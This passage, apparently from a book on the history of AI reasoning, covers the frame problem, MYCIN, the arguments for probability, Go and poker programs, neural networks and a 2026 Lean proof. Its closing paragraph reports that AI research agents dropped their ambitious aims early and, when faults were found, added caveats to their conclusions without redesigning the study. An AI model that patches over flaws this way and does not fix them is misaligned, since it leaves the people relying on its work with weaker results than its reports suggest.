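In February 1985 McCarthy (1985) agreed with Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, that non-monotonic reasoning had "essentially solved" the frame problem. Later that year McDermott and Steve Hanks found a simple story in which it failed. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person with it. The premises are:

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After loading, the gun is loaded.
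3. Shooting a person with a loaded gun kills them, which is an abnormal end to the fact that they were alive.
4. Every fact continues to hold after an action unless something is abnormal.

Everyone expects the person to die. If we work forwards in time, nothing suggests that loading is abnormal, so the person is still alive when the gun is loaded. Nothing suggests that waiting is abnormal either, so the gun stays loaded. The shot then kills the person, which is the only abnormality.

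But one can also work backwards. Suppose that nothing abnormal happens during the shooting, so the person survives. By premise 3, the gun cannot have been loaded when it was fired. It was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during the wait:

| | Intended answer | Unwanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
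| After shooting | dead | alive |
| Only abnormality | the shot ends a life | the wait unloads the gun |

The premises require at least one abnormality, and each answer has exactly one, so both answers are minimal. Circumscription can therefore conclude only that the person is either alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott showed that default logic gives the same two answers. Unlike the Nixon example, this one has an obvious right answer.

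After reading their report, McCarthy (1986) conceded that circumscription, combined with the existing theories of abnormality, in some cases "doesn't do what we want". But in a later exchange (Shanahan and Hayes, 1998), Hayes maintained that the shooting story did not seem a problem to him, while Murray Shanahan distinguished the story from the difficulty it exposes in certain approaches to the frame problem.

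### Later repairs

As a repair, Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the answer in which abnormal events happen as late as possible. This gives the intended result, because the shot comes after the wait. But Henry Kautz pointed out in 1986 that if someone parks a car in the morning and finds it missing in the evening, this rule leads to the strange conclusion that the car stayed there until the last possible moment. Hanks and McDermott also objected to the whole approach. They argued that researchers already knew which answer was right and were looking for an axiom that would produce it, so the axiom did nothing to justify the answer.

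Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, describes two repairs that lasted. The first, explanation closure, lists every action that can change a fact. If a loaded gun can stop being loaded only when someone unloads or fires it, we can deduce that it is still loaded after waiting. This is ordinary deduction again, and it depends on the list being complete.

The second repair used Reiter's own default for the frame problem, whereas Hanks and McDermott had translated McCarthy's abnormalities into default logic. Researchers also replaced statements about the effects of actions with rules that work in only one direction. The unwanted answer depends on using premise 3 backwards, to infer from the person's survival that the gun is empty. A one-way rule from "a loaded gun is fired" to "the person is dead" does not allow this inference, so the program can assume that the gun stays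 loaded.

Programs called answer set solvers can reason with such rules efficiently. By 2001 researchers had used them to build the RCS Advisor, which checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre if several parts of its control system failed. Explanation closure would have been awkward to use there, because flipping one switch could have many indirect effects.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved", but not the wider problem of deciding which facts are relevant. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard should update its belief about where the cup is, and perhaps its belief about a spoon in the cup, without going through everything else it knows. Jerry Fodor added a difficulty similar to Goodman's "grue" by defining a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes every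 particle in the universe, so whether most things stay the same depends on which properties we count.

Default logic also has drawbacks. In ordinary logic with "all" and "some", a program that searches long enough will find a proof of any conclusion that follows. Brewka and colleagues note that no program can guarantee even this for default logic with "all" and "some".

A default also does not measure how safe an assumption is. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner, and a program assumes that a ticket loses whenever this is consistent. There are 1,000 extensions, one for each possible winner. Every ticket wins in one of them, so the program cannot conclude that any particular ticket will lose. The same would be true with only two tickets. A program using probabilities would give each ticket a 99.9 per cent chance of losing in the first lottery and a 50 per cent chance in the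 second.

### Certainty factors

Expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists, needed some measure of confidence. One of the best known was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s to diagnose serious bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. One of its rules was roughly "if the organism is Gram-positive, round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus". The 0.7 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

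MYCIN's designers avoided ordinary probabilities partly because they lacked the data. They also found that a physician who put the evidence for a diagnosis at 0.7 would not accept that it was 0.3 in favour of the diagnosis being wrong. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive certainty factors x and y, the program combined them like this:

combined certainty = x + y(1 − x)

The second rule closes a fraction y of the gap between the first rule's value and 1. For values of 0.7 and 0.4, the result is 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82.

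MYCIN did well in tests. In a study published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis, without knowing which ones came from a computer. They found MYCIN's treatments acceptable 65 per cent of the time, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. MYCIN beat the best of the five by only two judgements out of 80, but it was at least comparable to them. This does not show that its arithmetic was sound, because its recommendations changed little when researchers rounded the certainty factors coarsely. One antibiotic often works against several organisms, so a treatment can be right even if the diagnosis is slightly wrong.

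In 1986 David Heckerman showed that MYCIN's formula for combining certainty factors makes sense if each factor is treated as a converted likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A positive certainty factor x corresponds to a ratio of 1/(1 − x), so factors of 0.7 and 0.4 correspond to ratios of 3.33 and 1.67. The product of these ratios is 5.56, which converts back to a certainty factor of 0.82. MYCIN's formula gives the same result, so the program was in effect multiplying likelihood ratios.

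Multiplying them is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. If three rules with certainty factors of 0.7 all use the same laboratory finding, the formula gives 0.97, although there is only one piece of evidence. Independence is especially unlikely when the hypothesis is false, because that case includes all the other diagnoses. Suppose half of the patients who do not have meningitis have flu, which often causes both fever and a cough, and half have a sprained ankle, which causes neither. In this group, patients with a fever are much more likely to have a cough than patients without a fever.

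A certainty factor also doesn't account for how common a disease is. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5.56 raises the probability of a disease from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent, or from 50 per cent to about 85 per cent. MYCIN's designers had wanted to avoid assumptions they had no data for, but the formula contained several they had not examined.

### The dispute over logic

By this time researchers disagreed openly about whether logic should be at the centre of artificial intelligence. Nils Nilsson defended its central role in his presidential address to the field's American association. Pentland and Fischler, in *A More Rational View of Logic* (1983), called his position "Logic Imperialism" and summarised it as the doctrine that the field studies how to represent knowledge in a logic-like language and draw conclusions using rules of inference.

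They agreed that logic can state anything we can specify accurately. But so can other systems, and a description can be possible without being useful, which is why nobody describes a human population using quantum mechanics. Their main objection was that deduction needs sufficient and consistent premises, while the evidence in real problems, especially in perception, is often insufficient and inconsistent.

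They also argued that deduction was inadequate even for some problems with perfect information. Two backpackers who want a fair and manageable way to share a load might have to solve an equation that has no exact formula for its answer, though a program can get as close as needed by repeated approximation. This example is weaker because the approximation also follows exact rules, so it counts against proving theorems as a method but not against rules in general.

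Peter Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) went further and argued that probability was all that reasoning under uncertainty required. In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes had objected that the information needed to assign numerical probabilities was not ordinarily available. Cheeseman replied that their objection treated a probability as a frequency in a long series of cases, when it could also measure how strongly someone should believe a statement given what they know. Where information was missing, he recommended spreading the probabilities as evenly as the known facts allowed. This helps, but an even spread over sequences and an even spread over numbers can lead to very different predictions, as the example of the 100 emeralds showed.

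Probability handles the Tweety case without any special machinery. If 950 of 1,000 birds can fly and the other 50 include 20 penguins, the probability that Tweety can fly is 95 per cent given that she is a bird and 0 given that she is a penguin. Neither figure has to change, because the second is about a smaller group of birds. The Nixon case is harder because the proportion of pacifists among Quakers and the proportion among Republicans do not determine the proportion among people who are both. A program would need that figure or an assumption that supplied it.

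In 1987 McDermott, who had helped invent non-monotonic logic, turned against the attempt to write down common sense as axioms. He argued in *A Critique of Pure Reason* that this work rested on the false assumption that much of ordinary thought is deduction, or close to it. He thought researchers would have to go back to writing programs and judging them by their performance, and he did not turn to probability as the general answer.

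Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) explained why rules with numbers attached go wrong. Suppose an expert system has the rules "if the sprinkler was on, the grass is wet (0.9)" and "if the grass is wet, it rained (0.7)". Each rule is sensible alone, but MYCIN multiplied certainty factors when it chained rules together, so a system like it would conclude from the sprinkler, with a certainty of 0.63, that it had rained. The sprinkler actually explains the wet grass and makes rain less likely. The chaining fails because the weight of a piece of evidence can depend on what else could explain it, while a rule of logic applies whatever else is known. Pearl's alternative was the Bayesian network, a graph with probabilities attached, which later became the basis of causal graphs.

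### What the arguments for probability prove

Two well-known arguments aim to show that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. The physicist Richard Cox published the first in 1946. He assumed that:

- a degree of belief is a single number
- a person's belief in "not A" depends only on their belief in A
- their belief in "A and B" depends only on their belief in A and their belief in B if A is true.

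Cox then used the fact that "A and B and C" means the same whether we first combine A with B or B with C, so both routes must give the same number. With some further assumptions about smoothness, the only ways of combining beliefs that satisfy this are multiplication and rescaled versions of it. Cox concluded that any such system of beliefs is ordinary probability, perhaps on a different scale. In 1999 Joseph Halpern found a counterexample with a finite number of statements, so the theorem needs stronger assumptions than many people had thought. Some critics also reject the first assumption. Someone may give heads a probability of one half both for a coin they have tossed a thousand times and for one they have never seen, and that single number doesn't show that they have more evidence about the first coin.

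The second argument is about betting and goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Suppose someone believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and to degree 0.6 that it won't. They will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets collects £1.20 and pays out £1, so they lose 20p whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A bookmaker can make one against someone if and only if that person's degrees of belief break the laws of probability. David Lewis extended the argument to learning, with bets against anyone who plans to revise their beliefs by a rule other than Bayes'.

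The argument assumes that people will buy or sell any bet at the price their beliefs suggest, and that the value of several bets is the sum of their separate values. A cautious person might refuse to bet at all. The usual reply is that the bets are only a way to reveal an inconsistency, since the person in the example values the same £1 at £1.20.

Neither argument determines the prior, so two lookouts who disagree about how common whales are can both satisfy Cox's assumptions and avoid every Dutch book.

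### What probability costs

A program that stored a probability for every possible state of a world with just 30 true-or-false variables would need a table of 2³⁰ entries, or more than a billion. A Bayesian network needs far fewer because it stores only the probability of each variable for each combination of its direct causes. If no variable has more than three direct causes, each needs at most eight probabilities, so the whole network needs at most 240.

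Calculating with a compact description can still be slow. If there is only one route between any two variables, the time to update all the probabilities grows roughly in proportion to the size of the network. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in networks of any shape is NP-hard, so its worst cases are at least as hard as those of interpreting line drawings. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that even guaranteeing a good approximation can be NP-hard. These results make it implausible that a brain calculates exact posteriors for everything it considers, but they do not favour logic, since many problems of deduction are just as hard.

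In 2011 the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that many Bayesian models gave too little attention to mental processes and to measuring the environment in which people learn. The next year two other psychologists, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis, argued that a theorist could adjust the priors, the likelihoods and the penalties for different errors until a model fitted almost any result, and that simpler models without Bayes' rule often fitted as well.

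This is a danger when data are scarce. In the lookout's example, a spout is eighteen times as likely with a whale as without one. If she says there is a 50 per cent chance of a whale, a theorist can explain this with a prior of about 5 per cent. If she says 90 per cent, a prior of 33 per cent will do. Any answer between 0 and 100 per cent has a prior to match, so testing the model takes at least two judgements. A lookout with the 5 per cent prior should be about 95 per cent sure after an independent second spout. If she isn't, changing the prior to fit her second answer would spoil the fit to her first. Many models do not pass this kind of test, but those of sight and touch and of the "super lead" pencils do, because the experimenters measured or controlled most of the quantities beforehand.

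Supporters answered the objection about mental processes with resource rationality, which Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths set out in detail in 2020. Researchers using this approach, which goes back to Herbert Simon, look for the procedure that makes the best use of limited time and memory. In 2014 Edward Vul and colleagues used it to study decisions by sampling, in which a person imagines a few possibilities, drawn according to their probability, and chooses the option that most of them support.

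Suppose someone has to choose between two answers, and the probability that the first is right could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally common. A person who knew the exact probability each time would choose correctly in 75 per cent of cases. These are the results for a person who only draws samples:

| Samples | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 70.0% |
| 5 | 71.4% |
| Unlimited | 75% |

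A single sample provides most of the improvement that sampling can give over tossing a coin. If each sample takes time that the person could spend on another decision, it may be best to stop after one or two. Someone who does this will sometimes give different answers to the same question, as people do, and will look irrational to anyone who ignores the time and effort of thinking. But a theorist can now adjust the penalty for each sample, as well as the prior, to fit the data. To test the theory, an experimenter has to change that penalty, for example by giving people less time, and predict the effect in advance.

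### Probabilities over programs

A Bayesian network covers only a fixed list of variables, whereas a logical statement beginning "for every x" also applies to people and objects nobody has mentioned yet. Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg, in *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, illustrate this with tug-of-war. People can judge a player's strength from the results of matches between teams of any size, even with new players or after hearing that somebody was not trying. Drawing a network for every such situation in advance would be hard.

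They propose that concepts are like small programs that include random choices. A simplified version of the tug-of-war program needs three definitions:

```
strength(x):    strong or weak, by the toss of a coin; fixed for each person
pull(x):        2 if strong, 1 if weak; halved in the one match in four when x is lazy
winner(x, y):   whoever pulls harder; toss a coin if they pull equally
```

To find out how strong Tom is likely to be if he beats Noah, we can run the program many times, throw away every run in which Noah wins, and look at Tom's strength in the rest. Tom is strong in about 70 per cent of them. If we then learn that Noah was lazy in that match, we also throw away the runs in which he wasn't, and the figure falls to 60 per cent. The definitions apply to any player, so the same program can handle any number of them, and a few more lines would cover teams. Tobias Gerstenberg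 and Noah Goodman reported in 2012 that a program like this closely predicted people's judgements of players' strength.

The program uses symbols and exact rules, as Newell and Simon's did, and the rules for throwing away runs amount to Bayes' rule. Other models put probabilities on grammars, as in the work on what Adam heard, or on logical formulas. In 2016 Steven Piantadosi and colleagues taught people invented words such as "wudsy", which might mean the tallest object that is either blue or green. They compared models that differed in which logical words they treated as basic. The models gave shorter formulas higher priors, so the choice of basic words affected how probable each meaning was. A model with only one basic connective, "not both", can express everything that "and", "or" and "not" can, but needs a long formula for a simple "or". Models with the full set of connectives fitted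 people's learning better, and those that also had words like "all" and "some" did better still.

These models have helped revive the idea that people think in an inner language. Rescorla traces the first systematic account of such a language to William of Ockham in the fourteenth century. Fodor published his version in 1975, and *The Best Game in Town*, by Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, argues that the evidence has grown stronger since then. The paper lists six typical features of such a language, including separate parts, logical operators, and roles that do not depend on what fills them, so that "John" means the same in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Some of the evidence comes from vision. People who try to remember several objects can forget an object's colour while remembering its orientation, and sometimes attach one object's features to another. These errors are to be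 expected if the mind stores features as separate symbols, and are harder to explain if it stores each object as a picture.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues treat the success of the probabilistic models as evidence that the mind contains something like their symbols, though they accept that this evidence is not conclusive and that neural networks may come to match the same data. Goodman and colleagues leave open how the mind carries out the inferences. Their caution seems right, because McCoy and Griffiths's network learned artificial languages from about as few examples as a Bayesian program did, without being given any symbolic rules. A formula or program can therefore describe well what a learner expects without being in the learner's head.

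## Was uncertainty the real obstacle?

Griffiths argues that logic fails where the evidence leaves more than one answer open. But researchers have also blamed the failures of logic-based models on other features that perception and language share. People use both without being able to say how, both depend on abilities that evolved over a very long time, both involve enormous numbers of possibilities, and computers got good at them only after training on a great deal of data. To choose between these explanations, we need tasks where they predict different results, and Go and poker are two of the best.

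### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from 1965 onwards that common sense does not consist of facts and rules. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) describes it as know-how, made up mostly of skills for dealing with things and people. He thought it was hopeless to try to give a computer this know-how, because programmers would have to write it out as a huge system of beliefs, along with the interests, feelings and bodily capacities that go with it.

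Someone carrying a full cup of tea across a room slows down, tightens their grip and steps round the dog without consulting any rules. A programmer could write the rule "keep a full cup level", but the program would also need a rule for when to ignore it, such as when emptying the cup into the sink. That rule would have exceptions too, and the list has no obvious end.

Dreyfus's brother Stuart added an account of how people acquire skills. A chess beginner follows rules about features anyone can identify, such as the number of pieces on each side. With experience, players start to see weaknesses and threats, and a grandmaster often sees the right move at once. Dreyfus saw no reason to think that grandmasters still follow the beginner's rules unconsciously.

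This fits what Chase and Simon found about chess masters, but Simon could explain the same speed with a large store of production rules triggered by patterns. Newell and Simon also defended their hypothesis by noting that nobody had a specific alternative. Dreyfus first answered that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, but he admits that this was not convincing. He found a better answer in the neural networks of the 1980s, whose designers supplied examples instead of rules.

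Later networks support half of his argument, because they acquired judgement that nobody had managed to write down, but did so without bodies. Language models may still depend on bodies indirectly, since they learn common sense from text by people who have them. That can't explain the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, though playing Go depends little on having a body.

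Dreyfus's view is also more compatible with Griffiths's than it seems. If a person's know-how includes a sense of what usually happens, it serves as a prior. People need a prior because the evidence is uncertain, and Dreyfus explains why programmers could not write it out.

### A billion years of practice

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, by arguing that evolution has had perhaps a billion years to improve seeing and moving, whereas abstract thought is recent and people do it badly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar argument in the early 1990s. If the 3.5 billion years of life on Earth were compressed into one day, people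 would have been writing for only about the last eighth of a second. Brooks thought that reasoning would be fairly simple once a machine could move about and react to the world, and he built insect-like robots that did this without a central model of their surroundings.

Moravec later estimated how much computing the eye does. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. He reckoned that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second. Many research machines in the 1970s ran a million instructions a second, so they would need 17 minutes just to detect the edges and movement in one second of vision. Moravec's robot, the Stanford Cart, stopped for 10 to 15 minutes after every metre to process its camera images. In 1979 it took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs.

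The argument explains well why researchers underestimated perception. People are aware of every step in long division but not of the steps in seeing, so division feels hard and seeing feels easy. But a task can be ancient and still be simple to automate. Mammals have regulated their body temperature for many millions of years, and a thermostat does something similar with one rule. Language is much younger than vision, yet it was just as hard to program. In both vision and language, the input does not determine the answer. Some of the priors may have come from evolution, as with the chickens that expected light from above although they had grown up with light from below.

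### Go and the size of the search

In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reviewed artificial intelligence for the Science Research Council, which funded university research. He blamed much of the field's disappointing progress on the combinatorial explosion of possibilities. A method could work in a toy world because that world was small, yet be useless outside it. The government then cut its support for the field at most British universities.

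Go is the best evidence that uncertainty was not the only obstacle. Two players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Both see the whole board and the rules are exact, so a long enough calculation would resolve any uncertainty. If uncertain evidence had been the only obstacle, programs should have mastered Go at about the same time as chess. But when Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, the best Go programs still played at the level of weak amateurs.

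A typical Go position has about 250 possible moves, compared with about 30 in chess, so looking four moves ahead means considering 3.9 billion positions instead of 810,000. Judging those positions is also harder. A chess program can estimate roughly who is ahead by counting the pieces, but in Go all the stones are alike, and whether a group survives can depend on stones on the far side of the board. Strong players talk about good and bad "shape", but nobody managed to turn this into a formula as useful as Shannon's.

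David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind got round both difficulties with AlphaGo, which they described in 2016. They trained one neural network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players until it could predict the next move 57 per cent of the time. They improved it by having it play against itself, then used positions from such games to train a second network to estimate who would win. When AlphaGo searched ahead, it used the first network to select moves to explore and the second to help evaluate the resulting positions. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

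Learned judgement made the difference. The improved first network won 85 per cent of its games without looking ahead against Pachi, a strong program that simulated 100,000 continuations before each move. When the full program beat the European champion in 2015, it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

So Lighthill was right that the number of possibilities alone can make a logic-based program fail, even when the answer follows from the rules. Game programs got around this by guessing the winner from the outcomes of earlier games, which treats a deductive problem as an inductive one. But combinatorial explosion does not explain the failures in vision. Waltz's program finished its search quickly, and even a complete search leaves four interpretations of the drawing of a block.

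### Poker

Poker was no harder for programs than Go, even though poker players cannot see each other's cards. So missing information alone does not prevent exact calculation, and a very small version of poker shows why.

Two players each put £1 in the pot. The first draws a card, which is equally likely to be high or low, and looks at it. She can give up the pot or bet another £1. If she bets, the second player, who has not seen the card, can fold or pay £1 to see it. If he pays, she wins the pot with a high card and loses it with a low one.

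The first player should always bet with a high card, but how often should she bluff with a low one? The table shows what she wins in total over 12 typical hands, six of them high:

| Bluffs with a low card | If the second player always folds | If the second player always pays |
|---|---|---|
| Never | £0 | £6 |
| One time in three | £4 | £4 |
| Every time | £12 | £0 |

If she never bluffs, an opponent who notices will fold whenever she bets, and she will only break even. She will also only break even if she always bluffs and her opponent always pays. Bluffing one time in three guarantees an average of £4 whatever the opponent does, and no other rate guarantees as much. Game theorists call a pair of strategies an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

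Real poker has far too many situations to work out by hand, so programs approach an equilibrium by playing against themselves. At each decision, the program keeps a running total of how much better it would have done with each alternative. This total is called the alternative's regret, and the program chooses alternatives with more regret more often. Its average play over many rounds approaches an equilibrium. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta used a version of this method on two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Their strategy was so close to perfect that someone playing against it for 12 hours a day for 70 years could not be confident of having found a flaw. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at the two-player game without fixed bet sizes. Neither program learned from human games or used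 a neural network.

These programs could calculate with uncertainty because the rules of poker and the pack of cards determine which hands are possible and how likely each one is, information that a viewer or listener has to supply when interpreting a scene or a sentence. The rules do not determine how a particular opponent plays, but an equilibrium strategy works without that information because it is safe against any opponent. It gives up some profit, since a player who knew that her opponent always folded would bluff every time.

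Griffiths's explanation therefore needs a qualification, which is that uncertainty is an obstacle when a problem does not include the possible answers or their probabilities. For example, vision and speech do not come with rules that specify how often light comes from above or how often people talk about nice beaches.

### Learning the judgement

The fourth explanation is that early researchers had too little data and computing power, and wrote rules when they should have built machines that learn. The best evidence for this is the history of neural networks, whose main ideas existed long before the networks worked well.

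In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify simple images. Each input had an adjustable weight, and the machine output "yes" if the total weight of the active inputs exceeded a threshold. After an error, it raised or lowered the weights of the active inputs.

Marvin Minsky built a learning network as a graduate student. On Brain Inspired, Griffiths said that Minsky gave it up because a network that did anything interesting would have to be far bigger than he could afford. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that machines with one layer of adjustable weights could not learn some simple distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is active. Such a machine answers "yes" when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than a threshold. Each weight must exceed the threshold, since either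 input alone should give "yes". The threshold cannot be negative, since the answer should be "no" when neither input is active. The two weights together must then also exceed the threshold, so the machine wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are active.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit in the middle can detect "at least one input" and another "both inputs", and the output unit can subtract the second from the first. The middle units were hard to train because the training data don't specify their correct outputs. Rosenblatt had tried to pass errors back through the layers, but according to Griffiths he did not have the right error signal. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that worked. It works back from the output to calculate how much a small change in each weight would alter the error, then moves every weight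 slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

The field may have declined less after *Perceptrons* than people remember. Griffiths found about as many papers on the subject in the decade after the book as in the decade before. Still, the book is usually said to have nearly killed the field, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that interest and funding fell. Papert, who co-wrote the book, later wrote in *One AI or Many?* that readers had taken it as proof that the whole approach was dead, when it had shown much less.

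In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a contest to recognise objects in photographs, using a network trained by backpropagation. It learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories in less than a week on two graphics chips. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best entry. Similar networks had been reading handwritten digits since the late 1980s, so most of the improvement came from more examples and faster chips.

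This is strong evidence that a lack of data and computing power held back neural networks, but weaker evidence that it held back logic-based models. A faster computer helped Deep Blue, but it would not have helped with the drawing of the block. The photographs supplied a record of which objects usually go with which images, which Waltz's program lacked. The Logic Theorist needed no examples to check whether a proof was valid. Data are essential for tasks in which the input does not determine the answer, as Griffiths's explanation predicts.

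### Networks that estimate probabilities

Griffiths argues that neural networks succeed at these tasks because they approximate probabilistic inference. Their training shows how they can do this without containing Bayes' rule.

Suppose a network sees the lookout's 67 spouts, 18 of which came from whales, and has to give a probability that each one is a whale. The spouts all look alike, so it gives the same probability, p, every time. The usual training penalty, called cross-entropy, is −log p when there was a whale and −log(1 − p) when there was not. Using natural logarithms, the total penalty is:

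| Network's probability of a whale | Total penalty over 67 spouts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 46.6 |
| 27% | 39.0 |
| 50% | 46.4 |
| 90% | 114.7 |

The penalty is lowest at 18/67, or 27 per cent, which is the posterior from Bayes' rule. Training pushes the network towards this answer although nobody has given it a prior or a likelihood. If the spouts differed in height, a large enough network with enough examples would learn a separate posterior for each height. But the answer is only right for seas like the one in the examples. In a bay with more whales, the network would keep giving 27 per cent until it had more training or some sign that it was somewhere else.

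A language model does the same thing with the next word. Griffiths sees it as combining three traditions, because it is a neural network that approximates probabilistic inference about text that people produced using symbolic systems such as grammar and programming languages. He also compares these models to production systems whose if-then rules are probabilistic and do not have to be written by hand.

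Fodor and Pylyshyn defended symbols in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) by arguing that human thoughts have parts that can be recombined, so anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". They held that a language of thought guarantees this ability and that networks lack such a language. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) replies that modern networks recombine parts well enough to undermine the argument. For example, about 67 per cent of the sentences produced by the small model GPT-2 had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training text. Networks still have odd lapses, such as giving a different response when a word is misspelled or its capital letters change. But people are not perfectly systematic either, and in both people and networks, knowledge of the world interferes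 with judgements of whether an argument is valid.

Griffiths and his co-authors conclude that symbols are still useful for describing the problems minds solve. They also conclude, more controversially, that neural networks give an increasingly complete account of how minds solve them.

### Do networks explain people?

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin found that researchers often start from the premise that if a model's results correlate with human behaviour or brain activity, the model does what people do. When they find such a correlation, they conclude that their model does what people do. The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone really believes the premise, because very different mechanisms can produce the same results. Researchers also seldom reason in reverse,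 from a mismatch in results to a difference between the model and people. When a network mistakes a panda for a gibbon after changes to the picture that no person would notice, researchers usually adjust the network and keep the claim that it resembles people.

A more believable premise is that if a model works as people do, its results will match theirs. But concluding from a match that the model works as people do is the same fallacy as concluding from a spout that there is a whale. The match can still be evidence, as the spout can, and it is stronger the less likely a match would be if the model worked differently. A network with millions of adjustable weights, trained on human data, might match people's behaviour for many reasons, so its match is weak evidence. A model that predicted an unusual pattern of mistakes without being trained to produce it would provide much stronger evidence.

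In a later paper, *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, Guest and Martin (2025) object to a change in what researchers want from models. They say that researchers before about 2010 used networks to explore the consequences of a theory, whereas later work tends to treat accurate prediction as the goal. The past-tense network belongs to the earlier kind. Pinker and Prince could learn something from its errors because Rumelhart and McClelland had proposed a definite idea about how children learn verbs.

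In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) draws a more positive lesson from the fact that one kind of gradual learning from errors underlies systems as different as language models and game-playing programs. He thinks this supports a modest version of the old theory that people learn by association, and removes an influential objection to it, that such learning is too limited. This is a reasonable conclusion about how people could learn, but as with Newell and Simon's programs, success alone does not show that people use the same method. Griffiths's explanation of why logic failed does not depend on this dispute, because it concerns the problems to be solved rather than the mechanism in people's heads.

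### A learned search with a logical check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

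Mathematicians and programmers checked the proof within about a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they established four things:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already examined it as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
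- The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent programs compared them.
- Every step is valid. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof, and two of these come with proofs, relative to set theory, that they can never accept a false one.

The log in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that Lean's own checker went through all 175,187 files and rejected none.

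The Logic Theorist divided its work in the same way. It used heuristics to choose what to try and rules of inference to ensure that each step it wrote down was valid. Newell, Shaw and Simon had to think of the heuristics themselves, while Claude learned its sense of what is worth trying from examples. A model that proposes steps for a checked proof does not have to be reliable, because a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make a false theorem pass the check.

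Translating mathematics into Lean has also become much faster. Two months earlier, Claude had translated the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*).

Logic alone could not check everything, though. The first item on the list is a question of meaning, so people who understood both Lean and number theory had to check it. The checkers also cannot show whether the proof contains ideas that will help with other problems. Mathematicians hoped most for such ideas, but Williams reports that the proof was too long and too rough for anyone to tell yet.

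### Checkable and open-ended tasks

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks where success is easy to verify and how well it does on open-ended ones. Its main evidence is an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Kirgis and colleagues gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent, with six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The original researchers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

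The agents did all the programming without help, but both papers got clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed ideas much like those of the original researchers, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers found faults, the agents added caveats to their conclusions instead of redesigning the study.

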